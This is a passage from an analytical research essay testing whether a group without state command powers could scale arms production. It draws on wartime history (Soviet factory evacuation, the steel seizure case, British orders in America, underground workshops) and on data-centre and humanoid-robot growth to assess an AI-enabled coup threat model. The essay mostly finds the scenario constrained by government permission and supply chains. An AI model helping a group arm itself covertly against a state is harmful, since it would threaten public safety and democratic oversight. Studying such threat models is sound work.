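After Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet government moved whole factories out of the German army's path. It set up an Evacuation Council within two days of the invasion. By the official Soviet count, workers dismantled 1,523 enterprises, most of them large, between July and November and sent them by rail to the Volga region, the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia. The move took about 1.5 million wagonloads. Millions of people went too, including many of the factories' workers, who often had to restart their machines in unfinished buildings in winter.

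The tank factory in Kharkov moved more than 1,700 kilometres to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals. It left in the autumn and was assembling its first tanks there by the end of December, partly from components brought from Kharkov.

The move severely disrupted production in the short run. Soviet aircraft production fell from more than 2,000 in September to about 600 in November because so many plants were on trains or still being unpacked, though the loss of territory and suppliers also contributed. But the factories that moved would otherwise have been captured or destroyed, and the Soviet Union could not have tripled its output of combat munitions between 1940 and 1944 without them.

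The Soviet evacuation is the strongest case for state control over plant, but requisition played almost no part in it because the state already owned the factories. A company could also move its own machines by train, but it could not take over a country's railways during an invasion, force workers to follow the machines under threat of prison, or make distant towns house those workers. The evacuation also preserved capacity that the Soviet Union had built over the previous decade, so it is better evidence of how a state survives an attack than of how quickly anyone can build an arms industry.

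### Truman and the steel mills

The American seizures depended on the president's legal authority, and in 1952 the courts tested how much of it he had without Congress. The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steel companies and their workers had been arguing over a new contract since late 1951. The union called a national strike for April 9. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

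Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress did nothing. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either statute that allowed it to take property. It argued that the procedure in one of them, the Defense Production Act, was too slow for the crisis, and that the president had an inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe.

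On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that it came from neither. He wrote that command of the armed forces did not include the power to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in such disputes. After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for about seven weeks.

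Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to later cases. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised his action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against its will. He put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had set other procedures that Truman did not use.

The government's main precedent was the seizure of North American Aviation, which Jackson had publicly defended as Roosevelt's attorney general. He replied that a judge could not treat an advocate's statements to the press as legal authority, even if the judge had been that advocate. He also thought the cases very different, because North American was under contract to supply the government, its owners had practically consented, and Congress had already allowed the seizure of plants that failed to fill government orders.

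The decision does not rule out every seizure without a statute. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, observes that only Black and Douglas insisted on specific authority in the Constitution or a statute. Clark believed that the president had extensive powers in a grave emergency if Congress had not prescribed a procedure. The Court might therefore uphold a seizure ordered during an invasion, even though it ruled against Truman.

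Douglas had a more practical objection. The government has to pay for what it takes, and only Congress can raise the money, so a president who seizes an industry by himself commits the government to compensation he can't fund on his own. This would matter a great deal to a president who wanted to build up arms production over several years without Congress, but less to someone who needs a plant for only a few weeks. Truman's government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks, and the companies followed its orders during that time.

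### How much depended on compulsion over owners

The American record contains almost no evidence that production surges depended on requisition or plant seizure. The threat of seizure may have been enough to make firms comply, since a firm that expects to lose its plant if it refuses an order will accept the order. Nazi Germany provides some evidence for this. Hayes finds in *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany* that the regime generally preferred incentives to force, but that a few spectacular exceptions intimidated other firms. The regime forced the sale of the aircraft maker Junkers in 1933, compelled companies to finance a synthetic fuel producer in 1934, and in 1937 all but confiscated iron ore fields that belonged to heavy industry. Counting seizures would greatly understate the effect of such a policy.

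The threat seems to have been much weaker in the United States. Roosevelt could place obligatory orders from September 1940, yet Alcoa bargained hard over new aluminium plants the following year and got very good terms. The law let the president demand goods that a firm was able to make, and take its existing plant if it refused, but this helped little with Alcoa because the government needed new smelters and the skill to run them. The threat probably worked better on firms that already made what the government wanted.

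There is a stronger case that limitation orders were necessary, at least for converting a prosperous industry within months. Without them, a private buyer would have to offer much higher prices, and if it wanted a whole industry, the last firms to switch could demand a fortune. But a small group might not need a whole industry. It could buy one car manufacturer and stop making cars there whenever it liked, as the company in Forethought's scenario does with its own factories. It could then produce only what that manufacturer's plants could make, while a government could convert the rest of the industry too.

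The government could also use these powers against the group by banning its product or seizing its factories before it had finished converting them. Thirty soldiers were enough to take over Montgomery Ward because nobody there was prepared to fight them, but a government could not count on a lack of resistance if it waited until a company had armed itself.

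## Production without command powers

Between 1938 and early 1941, Britain and France paid for a large expansion of the American arms industry, although neither government could compel American firms to do anything. If the third premise is right that nobody can reach wartime rates of production without command powers, their money should have achieved little.

### British and French orders in the United States

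In June 1938 the British bought 250 Lockheed Hudson reconnaissance aircraft and 200 Harvard trainers, and the following January they ordered another 200 Harvards. *North American Supply* (Hall, 1955), the British official history of these purchases, puts the cost at about $43 million. This was small by later standards, but the US Army and Navy together did not have much more than that to spend on aircraft in the year to June 1938.

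France had to pay cash for American planes because it had defaulted on its First World War loans, and an American law, the Johnson Act, forbade new credit to it. HistoryNet recounts that Jean Monnet, who led the French mission, arrived in December 1938 hoping to buy 1,000 military aircraft and insisted on secrecy. But in January 1939 members of Congress learned that the French had won the right, over the War Department's objections, to negotiate for a new and secret plane, and they protested angrily.

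France ordered about 2,000 planes and more than 6,000 engines between 1938 and the end of 1939. Its orders led the American engine maker Pratt and Whitney to double its capacity in the summer of 1939. In March 1940 Alben Barkley, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said that American factories could make 7,290 aircraft engines a year before the Allies started buying and 19,280 now, and that a new Allied programme would raise this to 29,280. Barkley was defending the sales against critics, and his figures are for capacity, not output. Even so, engine capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6 in less than two years, mostly because foreign buyers were paying, while the United States was at peace.

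The new programme began as a much bigger plan. In January 1940 an Allied mission reported that American industry could deliver 8,400 airframes and 13,650 engines by September 1941, for about $1.5 billion. The British Air Ministry, which had its own experience of late deliveries, expected no more than about 4,800 aircraft. The Allies settled on 4,600 for $614 million, which still required the industry to at least double its output.

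### Paying for other people's factories

Arthur Purvis, who ran the British Purchasing Commission, found that American banks were "bursting with money" but manufacturers were afraid to borrow it. They distrusted Roosevelt's government, did not know who would win the 1940 election, and worried that the Allies would default again. The buyers therefore had to pay large sums in advance, sometimes 60 per cent of an order, and often pay for the plant as well.

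In April 1940 the chemical company DuPont offered to build an explosives plant at Memphis, Tennessee, and suggested that the British government should own it. The two sides signed a contract on June 10. DuPont finished the plant on December 13 and had powder ready for delivery in January. The plant cost the British $25 million, against an original estimate of $17 million. The Defense Plant Corporation, founded in August 1940, used much the same arrangement. Britain had used it earlier, as a foreign buyer with no authority over DuPont, which is good evidence that this part of the wartime system needed only money.

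| What Britain helped to pay for | British capital, $ million | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-engine lines | over 80 | Packard, Wright, Pratt and Whitney, Allison |
| Explosives plants | about 36 | DuPont in Tennessee, Hercules in New Jersey |
| Shipyards, for 60 merchant ships | 17 | Henry Kaiser in California, Todd-Bath in Maine |
| Tank plants, for about 2,086 tanks | 16.5 | Pullman, Pressed Steel Car, Baldwin, Lima |

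The four firms in the last row had never made a tank. British experts chose the site for Kaiser's yard at Richmond, the first of the yards that made him famous.

The total is uncertain, but the main estimates agree fairly well. In 1945 the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Hugh Dalton, told the UK Parliament that Britain had spent about £43 million (roughly $173 million at the wartime exchange rate) on American munitions factories and their equipment in 1939–41. Congress heard a figure of $171 million for 61 plants. Hall gives "well over $200 million" for all capital assistance, which also covered costs such as training workers and paying American tax on the money.

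These sums were small compared with the value of the orders. Hall puts British spending on American war supplies before March 1941 at about $3.2 billion, more than half of it on aircraft. He seems to count commitments as well as payments, because at the start of November 1940 Britain had ordered $2 billion of munitions and machinery and had paid only $785 million of that.

Allied contracts accounted for 40 per cent of American aircraft production before Pearl Harbor. American officials thought the early orders had saved their country a great deal of time. Henry Morgenthau, the Treasury secretary, believed that the purchases of 1938 and early 1939 had put the aircraft industry six months ahead, and those of early 1940 another twelve. He had supported the sales from the start and so had reason to overstate their benefit, but the new engine lines did exist when Roosevelt asked for 50,000 planes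 a year in May 1940.

Britain received far less than it had hoped. The Evening Post's *Heavy Spending* (1940) reported in September that about ten American military planes a day were reaching Britain, and that people hoped for about 70 a day by the next summer. In all of 1941, Britain received 5,012, or just under 14 a day. All but 189 came from its own cash contracts. It also received 1,032 tanks that year, only 250 of them medium tanks, and no new anti-aircraft guns.

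The gap between growth in the industry and in British deliveries matters for a small group. New arms factories take a year or more to reach full production, and by then other buyers may want their output, as the American government did in this case.

### Options, engines and machine tools

When the Allies paid for engine plants, they also got options on the output for the rest of the war. An option let them buy before other customers, so it worked rather like a priority rating they had bought. A British official wrote in May 1940 that these options would give the Allies "complete control of the situation".

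That control lasted about two months. By July, finished US Army airframes were standing idle for lack of engines, and the American government refused to release engines for export while the shortage lasted. Lord Beaverbrook, the British minister for aircraft production, protested that the engines belonged to Britain. He also didn't want to tell the Americans how many airframes his own factories were making. British representatives in Washington soon found that they would get no engines without those figures, and handed them over in September. After Britain disclosed more about its military position in October, the Americans released 2,300 engines.

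Britain bought American machine tools because a lathe could help produce weapons for years, at a fraction of the dollar cost of the finished weapons. In February 1940 British officials expected to spend more on American machine tools in the first year of war than on American aircraft and ground munitions combined. When France fell in June, Britain also took over the French orders. By August, British orders due over the next six months came to about $120 million of the $180 million in machine tools that American manufacturers were forecast to produce. The American forces, which had just begun to rearm, found this intolerable.

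Export licences began to stall. American arms contractors could apply for a priority and take tools that Britain had already ordered. The British Purchasing Commission warned London that the US Army and Navy regarded the tools as their own and that "our allotments are more or less on sufferance". In October the two sides agreed on a working committee with British members, but an all-American body still made the final decision.

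Britain lost very little. By late January 1941 the Americans had released about 11,000 machine tools under the agreement and diverted no more than 300. But British negotiators had to persuade American officials that the tools would produce more weapons by the spring if they went to Britain. Britain's contracts alone would not have secured the tools, and a company that the government distrusted could not have made the same argument.

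Britain also tried to use its purchases to keep metals from Germany. In the spring of 1940 it guaranteed its orders for molybdenum, a metal used to harden steel. The American producers welcomed the business but would not promise to stop selling to Germany and Russia. Climax, the largest of them, offered only to warn Purvis unofficially about suspicious orders from neutral countries. Copper producers were more sympathetic, and Purvis wanted to place British copper orders himself so that he could ask for personal promises in return. Hall concludes that none of this could work properly until Washington introduced export licences in July.

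### Running out of dollars

British holdings of gold and dollars fell from $2.1 billion at the end of 1939 to $1.57 billion in June 1940 and $897 million in September. The Treasury thought it needed about $600 million just to keep trade running. It had also taken on the French war contracts, worth about $800 million, without getting the French gold that was meant to pay for them. The reserve reached its lowest point, $12 million, in April 1941.

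New orders had nearly stopped long before that. On October 15, 1940, the British ambassador told Morgenthau that "the red light had gone up about finance". For the next five months deliveries continued under old contracts, but Britain could place few new ones. American officials kept telling the British to go ahead with orders, but manufacturers had to judge whether Britain could pay. Some refused the orders, and others asked for advance payments that Britain could not afford.

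The Lend-Lease Act of March 1941 ended the stalemate. The American government now placed and paid for new orders itself and passed the goods on to Britain. Britain kept paying for its earlier contracts, most of which ran out in 1942.

Britain's purchasing power also depended partly on command power at home. It raised dollars by issuing vesting orders, which compelled British owners of listed American securities to transfer them to the Treasury. Two such orders in early 1940 covered securities worth about $310 million. A private company can sell only its own investments. The Allies were therefore like private buyers only in that they had no authority over their suppliers.

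### The price of American consent

Whether the Allies could buy American arms depended on American law. When war broke out in September 1939, an embargo stopped arms exports to the countries fighting until Congress lifted it on November 4. Buyers then still had to pay in full before the goods left port. Before the war, British ministers had been reluctant to pay for a reserve of factories in America because nobody could promise that the factories would be allowed to deliver.

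Roosevelt wanted the Allies to win, but he still required them to stop bidding against each other, say in advance what they meant to buy, and show how much money they had. From that autumn, Washington asked for weekly reports on orders and deliveries, including purchases through private traders. The US State Department's *Aide-Mémoire Communicated by the British Ambassador to the Department of State* (1939) records that Britain and France told the Americans their new joint purchasing board had instructions to keep Washington informed of what it bought.

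The terms became stricter as the United States rearmed. In November 1940 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, agreed to let Britain order equipment for ten divisions on the condition, which Britain accepted, that its contracts let the American government take the goods at any time.

Lord Lothian, the British ambassador, had told the Americans in July that they could not add a large arms programme to an undisturbed civilian economy. Hall agrees, writing that American industry's ability to deliver was "a political, not a physical, question". This supports the view that command powers were necessary, though Britain had an interest in getting the Americans to ration themselves. The record of 1938–41 suggests that Lothian was right about a programme of the size Britain needed by then, but that smaller ones could be added without disturbing the civilian economy. With about eight or nine million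 Americans out of work, money alone had more than doubled engine capacity. It became much less effective once a second large buyer, which could make the rules, wanted the same machine tools.

### Data centres and the war plants compared

The companies that build data centres for AI have no command powers either, but they have far more money than Britain had in 1940. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta at more than $210 billion between July and September 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times the roughly $250 billion that Fitzgerald's figures imply for 2024.

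The table compares this with the US government's investment in war plant, which totaled about $17 billion. The first row spreads that total evenly over four years. American GDP averaged about $181 billion a year over those years and is roughly $32 trillion in 2026.

| | Spending a year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Public war plant, average for 1941–44 | $4.2 billion | 2.3% |
| Four technology companies, 2024 | $250 billion | 0.9% |
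| Four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |

By this measure, four companies are now investing as heavily as the wartime government invested in factories. The match is partly a coincidence. Wartime spending was concentrated in short periods: in the first half of 1942, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation alone authorised spending on plants at an annual rate of about 5 per cent of GDP. The companies also build outside the United States, and their totals include assets such as Amazon's warehouses. Much of the money goes on chips that will be out of date within several years, and some of the increase since 2024 reflects higher prices. Still, it is hard to argue after 2026 that only a state can pay for industrial plant on a wartime scale.

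Factories and equipment were the cheaper part of the American surge, however. In 1944 the United States spent a share of GDP on national security nearly twenty times the share these companies invest. The companies can spend so much because they expect customers to pay for what the data centres do, but weapons for a coup would have no customers.

Construction can also be fast without compulsion. Elon Musk's company xAI said it built the first stage of its Colossus data centre, also in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. DuPont's powder plant there had taken about six months. xAI had an advantage, though, because it started with an empty factory building. It also had to bring in gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough power in time.

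### Buying a place in the queue

Data-centre companies use long contracts to do some of what priority ratings did. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy power for twenty years from a reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with the Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 wafers a month, a large part of the world's output. The letters aren't binding, but the manufacturers can use them to decide which customer to expand for. Like the Allied options on engines, these deals move a buyer up the queue because it has promised money early.

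High demand can have an effect like that of a limitation order. In December 2025 the American memory maker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory under its consumer brand, Crucial, to supply its larger customers better. The War Production Board had to ban civilian car production to free the car plants, whereas Micron gave up a consumer business voluntarily because data centres paid better. But Micron was one of several memory makers, and shoppers could still buy from its rivals at a higher price.

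Some limits remain no matter how much a buyer offers. New memory plants take years to build, so for a while more money mostly raises the price of chips and changes who gets them. Power has also been slow to arrive. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Texas's pause on grid approvals in August 2026 was a different kind of obstacle, because companies can get those approvals only from the authorities.

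The companies' finances are also under strain. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, puts the combined free cash flow (the cash left after investment) of Google, Meta and Amazon at $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was negative $45.2 billion. The four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their results.

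They can cover such a gap more easily than Britain could in 1940, because investors still expect them to make a profit. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities. Meta plans to raise $95 billion with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which sell it chips. These suppliers are helping to finance their customer, whereas in the 1940s the customer had to protect its suppliers from loss. The chip companies would presumably stop if they thought the data centres would never make a profit.

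This spending is good evidence for the early, civilian stage of Forethought's scenario, but much weaker evidence about arms production. Data centres can't make weapons, and nobody has yet spent comparable sums on general-purpose robots and the factories to build them.

### Armies without a state

Britain and the data-centre companies worked in the open. Underground armies have had to make weapons while a government tried to stop them, and they have produced far less.

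The Haganah, the main Jewish armed force in British-ruled Palestine, is one of the more successful examples. It had money from supporters abroad, skilled workers and a friendly population to hide its workshops. Between October 1947 and July 1948 the workshops produced about 16,000 submachine guns, 150,000 grenades, 210 mortars and 3 million cartridges. For most of the months before Israel declared independence in May 1948, Britain was preparing to leave, so the workshops did much of their work while the state that had banned them was withdrawing. The totals also include output from the first weeks after independence.

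Three million cartridges is fewer than 200 for each submachine gun, enough for less than a minute of continuous fire. The workshops also made no tanks, aircraft or heavy artillery. The new state had to buy those and most of its rifles abroad, mainly from Czechoslovakia.

The Polish Home Army, which fought the German occupation, had over 300,000 members in 1944. Its secret workshops made several hundred thousand hand grenades but only about 700 of its best-known submachine gun, the Błyskawica. Most of its firearms came from stocks hidden in 1939, from the Germans or from Allied parachute drops. When the Warsaw rising began in August 1944, most Home Army fighters in the city had no gun.

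More money would have helped the Home Army only a little, because a bigger workshop used more material, employed more people who might talk under torture, and was easier to find. An underground group therefore has good reason to keep its workshops small and scattered, even though an open factory produces more cheaply as it grows.

Islamic State produced on a larger scale because it did not have to hide from a local government. From 2014 it controlled Mosul and a large area of Iraq and Syria. Conflict Armament Research investigators visited its workshops around Mosul in late 2016 and found standard designs and central quality control. They estimated that the group had made tens of thousands of rockets and mortar rounds in the months before the Iraqi army attacked the city.

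But Islamic State is a poor example of production without command powers, because it was the state in the area it held. It taxed several million people, seized factories and could kill anyone who refused to work. Even with these powers, it relied on captured tanks and artillery and bought much of its material through Turkey. Its production depended on territory its army had already won, and it lost the workshops when it lost that territory.

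Ukraine's drone makers are a mixed case because most are private firms, but they sell to a state at war. The defence ministry bought about 1.5 million drones in 2024 and planned to buy some 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in late 2025 that the industry could make $35 billion worth of drones and missiles in 2026, more than his government could afford to buy. Hundreds of firms entered the business without being ordered to, which is evidence that demand can draw firms into war production. But the state also exempts many of their workers from conscription, and the firms still depend on parts from China, whose government can restrict the supply. Cheap drones suit small producers much better than tanks did, so a small group today could do more with a workshop than the Haganah could.

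### Money, scale and permission

Money mattered less in these cases than whether the government allowed the work. The Haganah had rich supporters, but it could not have used their money to build an engine plant while the British ruled Palestine, because the authorities did not allow such work. Britain had much less to spend in America than the data-centre companies have now, but the American government allowed the work, and Britain got engine lines, shipyards and tank factories within about a year of asking.

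Scale also depends on permission, because large factories are hard to hide. A group can make grenades and light weapons in secret, but for anything that needs a big plant, it needs the consent of whoever governs the place, or the government must not know what the plant is for. Premise 3 is therefore too strong. A buyer without command powers can expand arms production several-fold if the local state allows it, at least from a low base and while there are spare workers. A group arming against that state can't expect its consent once the group's purpose is known.

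A company might try to get permission for a civilian factory and convert it later. The four technology companies have shown how much a government will let a private firm build when it sees no threat. But they have had to ask for grid connections and publish their spending every quarter. A robot factory on the same scale would be just as visible to the government, which would still have to judge from the outside whether the owner meant to keep making civilian goods.

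## What AI could replace and what it could not

A company that wanted to convert its robot factory to make weapons would first have to get metal, money, workers and buildings, and it could not order anyone to supply them. AI could help the company deal better with people who are free to refuse, or it could do their work so that the company no longer needed them. Only doing their work would replace command power, and that depends mostly on robots.

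### A better plan for the same steel

Some of the War Production Board's difficulties with materials were clerical, such as its late answers to firms' quarterly applications. An AI system could read every application on the day it arrived, compare it with the drawings of the product, and redo the schedule whenever a shipment was late. Agencies also overstated their needs on purpose, and an AI system could catch some of this. Engineers can work out how much steel goes into a tank, so a request for double that amount would stand out. A request for twice as many tanks as the army could use would be harder to catch, because the right number depends on what the generals plan to do. An agency could also use its own AI to make an inflated request more convincing.

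The mills followed the Board's schedule because the law required them to, but a company can't impose its schedule on anyone else. A company that owned a mine, a steel mill and a factory could move metal between them as it liked, but it would have to make offers to everyone outside the company. AI could help by finding more suppliers, estimating what each would accept, and redesigning products to avoid parts that nobody will sell. In humanoid robots the scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if all of them were used for humanoids. They add that better software has often made up for simpler hardware, for example in robots that do precise work with basic grippers.

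Redesign helps less when a foreign government controls the supply. Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* cites a McKinsey estimate that China controls up to 90 per cent of the permanent magnets used in robots' joint motors. It adds that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would cost almost three times as much without Chinese components. Even if a rich company accepted the higher price, new suppliers would take time to build, and until they existed, the Chinese government could stop the company by refusing export licences.

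### Ten million robots for $300 billion

The American munitions industry employed about ten million people at its peak. In AI Frontiers, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, uses a price of $30,000 for a mass-produced robot. At that price, ten million robots would cost $300 billion, less than half of what four technology companies expect to invest in 2026. No manufacturer could deliver that many robots, though a few companies could already afford them.

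Investors would probably pay for the factories if the robots could do a person's job. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a robot that costs $100,000 and does five times the work of someone earning $50,000 a year. Such a robot would pay for itself in less than six months, and outside investors would invest heavily in making more. Finance is therefore the wartime power that AI comes closest to replacing, as long as the company has a civilian business that investors find credible.

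But the same returns would attract everyone else. Binder expects investors to outbid other users for machinery and construction workers, and expects physical goods to become more expensive at first. A small group would be competing with many other bidders, some of which might be states.

So far the spending has come well before the returns. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla's profit in the third quarter of 2026 fell 43 per cent to $787 million, partly because of its spending on AI and Optimus. Tesla had expected to invest more than $25 billion over the year, about three times as much as in 2025. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that it has since lowered the forecast to about $20 billion.

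### Workers under AI direction

AI could raise output before robots were good enough to replace workers. In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar imagine factory workers wearing cameras and microphones while AI tells each of them how to do the job better. Their paper, which they call a rough research note, multiplies three gains to estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold.

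| Gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers move to manual jobs |

The factor of three for better management looks high. The third part of Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more from its inputs than the average plant. He estimates that AI could close only about a third of this gap, because the rest reflects things like location, pricing and data errors. If better management added a sixth to output instead of tripling it, the total gain would be between four- and fivefold. The two estimates rest on different studies and measures of productivity, but the difference between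 them shows how uncertain the tenfold figure is.

The last factor is also a feature of a whole economy. One company can't move a country's office workers into its factories, but it might not have to. If AI had taken their jobs, many would be looking for work, as millions of Americans were in 1940. They could still see what they were making and refuse to make it. Better instructions can make willing workers more productive, but the company would still need their consent.

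### What robots could do in late 2026

Robots would remove that need if they could do the work. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) gives the latest count by the research firm Counterpoint. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. More than 16,000 of those shipped between July and September, about as many as Denain and Rivière estimate for all of 2025. Compared with Counterpoint's figures for the first half of the year, this implies a doubling time of about eight months.

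There is no reliable total for humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports Smart Analytics Global's worldwide count of 19,100. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists this alongside Counterpoint's 22,000 and an industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of another Chinese industry body put China's shipments at more than 40,000. The higher figures come from organisations that promote the industry. Whichever count is right, production is clearly growing fast. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* describes one maker of cheap consumer robots that went from its 5,000th robot to its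 10,000th in two weeks.

Few of these robots do useful work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* finds that entertainment, research and collecting training data still accounted for over 60 per cent of shipments. In the third quarter, growth came mainly from service jobs in places like shops and amusement parks, while most robots in factories and warehouses were there as experiments. Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robot hands, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 but put only a few thousand to real work. In one of the better demonstrations, eight robots at a tablet factory loaded and sorted devices around the clock for six days, but this is much simpler than building another robot.

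In 2025 IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* argued that existing suppliers could support tens or even hundreds of thousands of humanoids, but that no capable, efficient and safe one existed. Production figures since then support the claim about suppliers, but it is still mostly true that no such robot exists for factory work.

Binder thinks this could change quickly once AI is good enough, because he thinks control is what robots lack. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines with simple grippers can do skilled work if something intelligent operates them. He also points out that factory robots need not look like people. Tesla's experience fits his view less well. According to 易, its managers call the hands the most difficult hardware in its Optimus robot, because they use custom gears and must be durable.

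A much slower path is also possible. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that machines often struggle with physical skills that people find easy. In its example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as replacing an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year. On these assumptions, AI takes over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23, but a company would still need people to do the physical work in a weapons factory for two decades after AI could design one.

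### Converting car plants without a ban

The most optimistic production estimate relies on converting existing factories, as the Americans did in 1942. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd notes that manufacturers make about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each, while a humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms. If the car plants could make half their current output by weight in robots, they would produce about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years, but he asks readers who know manufacturing whether it is feasible. He calculates that without converting car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years of yearly doubling.

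Weight is a poor guide to how many humanoids a car plant could make, because each humanoid has 20 to 40 high-precision reducers. Based on Denain and Rivière's list of parts, a billion humanoids would need about 2,000 times the world's annual output of planetary reducers, one of the main types. Assuming that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and more than 15 million only if things went unusually well.

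Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied to Todd by comparing robot production to wartime aircraft production. He thought combat aircraft output had grown about tenfold in one to two years early in the war, then slowed to roughly doubling each year. From this he guessed that a comparable effort could take robot production from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years. He guessed it would take about one year if superintelligent AI directed everything and governments waived their rules. He called these wild guesses.

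The wartime record supports a much lower figure. Going from 10,000 to a billion robots a year in five years would require output to grow tenfold every year. American fighter output grew by a factor of 2.8 a year after the wartime shock, a rate that would turn 10,000 robots a year into 1.7 million over the same period. Synthetic rubber, the fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, which would give about 22 million. The faster of Kokotajlo's guesses also assumes a cooperative government, which a group planning a coup could have only while it kept its purpose secret.

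Tesla is now trying a small-scale conversion of a car plant. It built its last Model S and Model X cars in Fremont, California, in early May 2026, and on October 21 it announced that it had started to make Optimus robots in the same space. That took about five and a half months, less than the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière give for retooling an American car plant. The government did not have to ban production of the cars, because Tesla owned the plant and chose to stop making them.

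But starting a production line is much easier than producing in large numbers. Tesla has not said how many robots it has made. Elon Musk wants to make 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is about a million a year, twice what the world's current output of reducers could support on Denain and Rivière's figures. In Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026), Musk says of Optimus that "there is no existing supply chain". The robot has about 10,000 parts, and the slowest supplier limits production. He expects to deliver to other companies only around the end of 2027, and he has missed earlier targets. By contrast, defence work made up about 95 per cent of the car industry's business in 1942, five months after the industry built its last civilian cars.

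A company could also build or lease factories. Building one takes 6 to 9 months in China at best and more than two years in most Western countries. Denain and Rivière calculate that making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that some 40,000 people would be needed to build these plants and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. AI could speed up the design and scheduling, and robots might later replace the builders. But AI can't issue a building permit or approve the purchase of a car manufacturer, so the company would still depend on the authorities.

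### How fast machines could copy themselves

All these estimates concern ordinary factories. The case that AI could replace command powers depends more on self-reproducing growth, in which robots build the factories that make more robots.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways, assuming today's machines and plentiful AI to run them. American manufacturing each year produces value equal to about half its physical capital. If all of this went into new capital, the stock would double in about two years, or perhaps in one if AI ran the plants better. In the second estimate, a $100,000 robot that does six times the work of a person earning $40,000 would earn back its price in five months. New factories are much more expensive than space in existing ones, which lengthens this to one to two years, but AI could roughly halve that by replacing the human engineers. Their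 main estimate is about a year, although at one point they say "a few years".

Binder's estimate is more detailed. He combines the American input-output tables for 2017, which cover about 400 industries, with official data on how much equipment each industry has. Binder looks for the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything. In symbols,

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

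where x is the output of each industry. A gives the goods that each dollar of output uses up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital needed to produce it. The growth rate is g.

Suppose there is only one industry, and it makes $100 of machines a year with a stock of $100 of machines. It uses up $35 of its output in production and needs another $10 to replace worn-out machines. It can add the remaining $55 to its stock, so g is 0.55 a year and the stock doubles in about 15 months.

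The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows how the result changes as Binder adds costs.

| Assumptions | g, per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as they do now | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| The same, but paying for robots and computers | 0.56 | 1.2 years |
| The same costs, with plants running around the clock | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Also harder mining, costlier energy and construction delays | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
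| Also leaving part of the output for consumers | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

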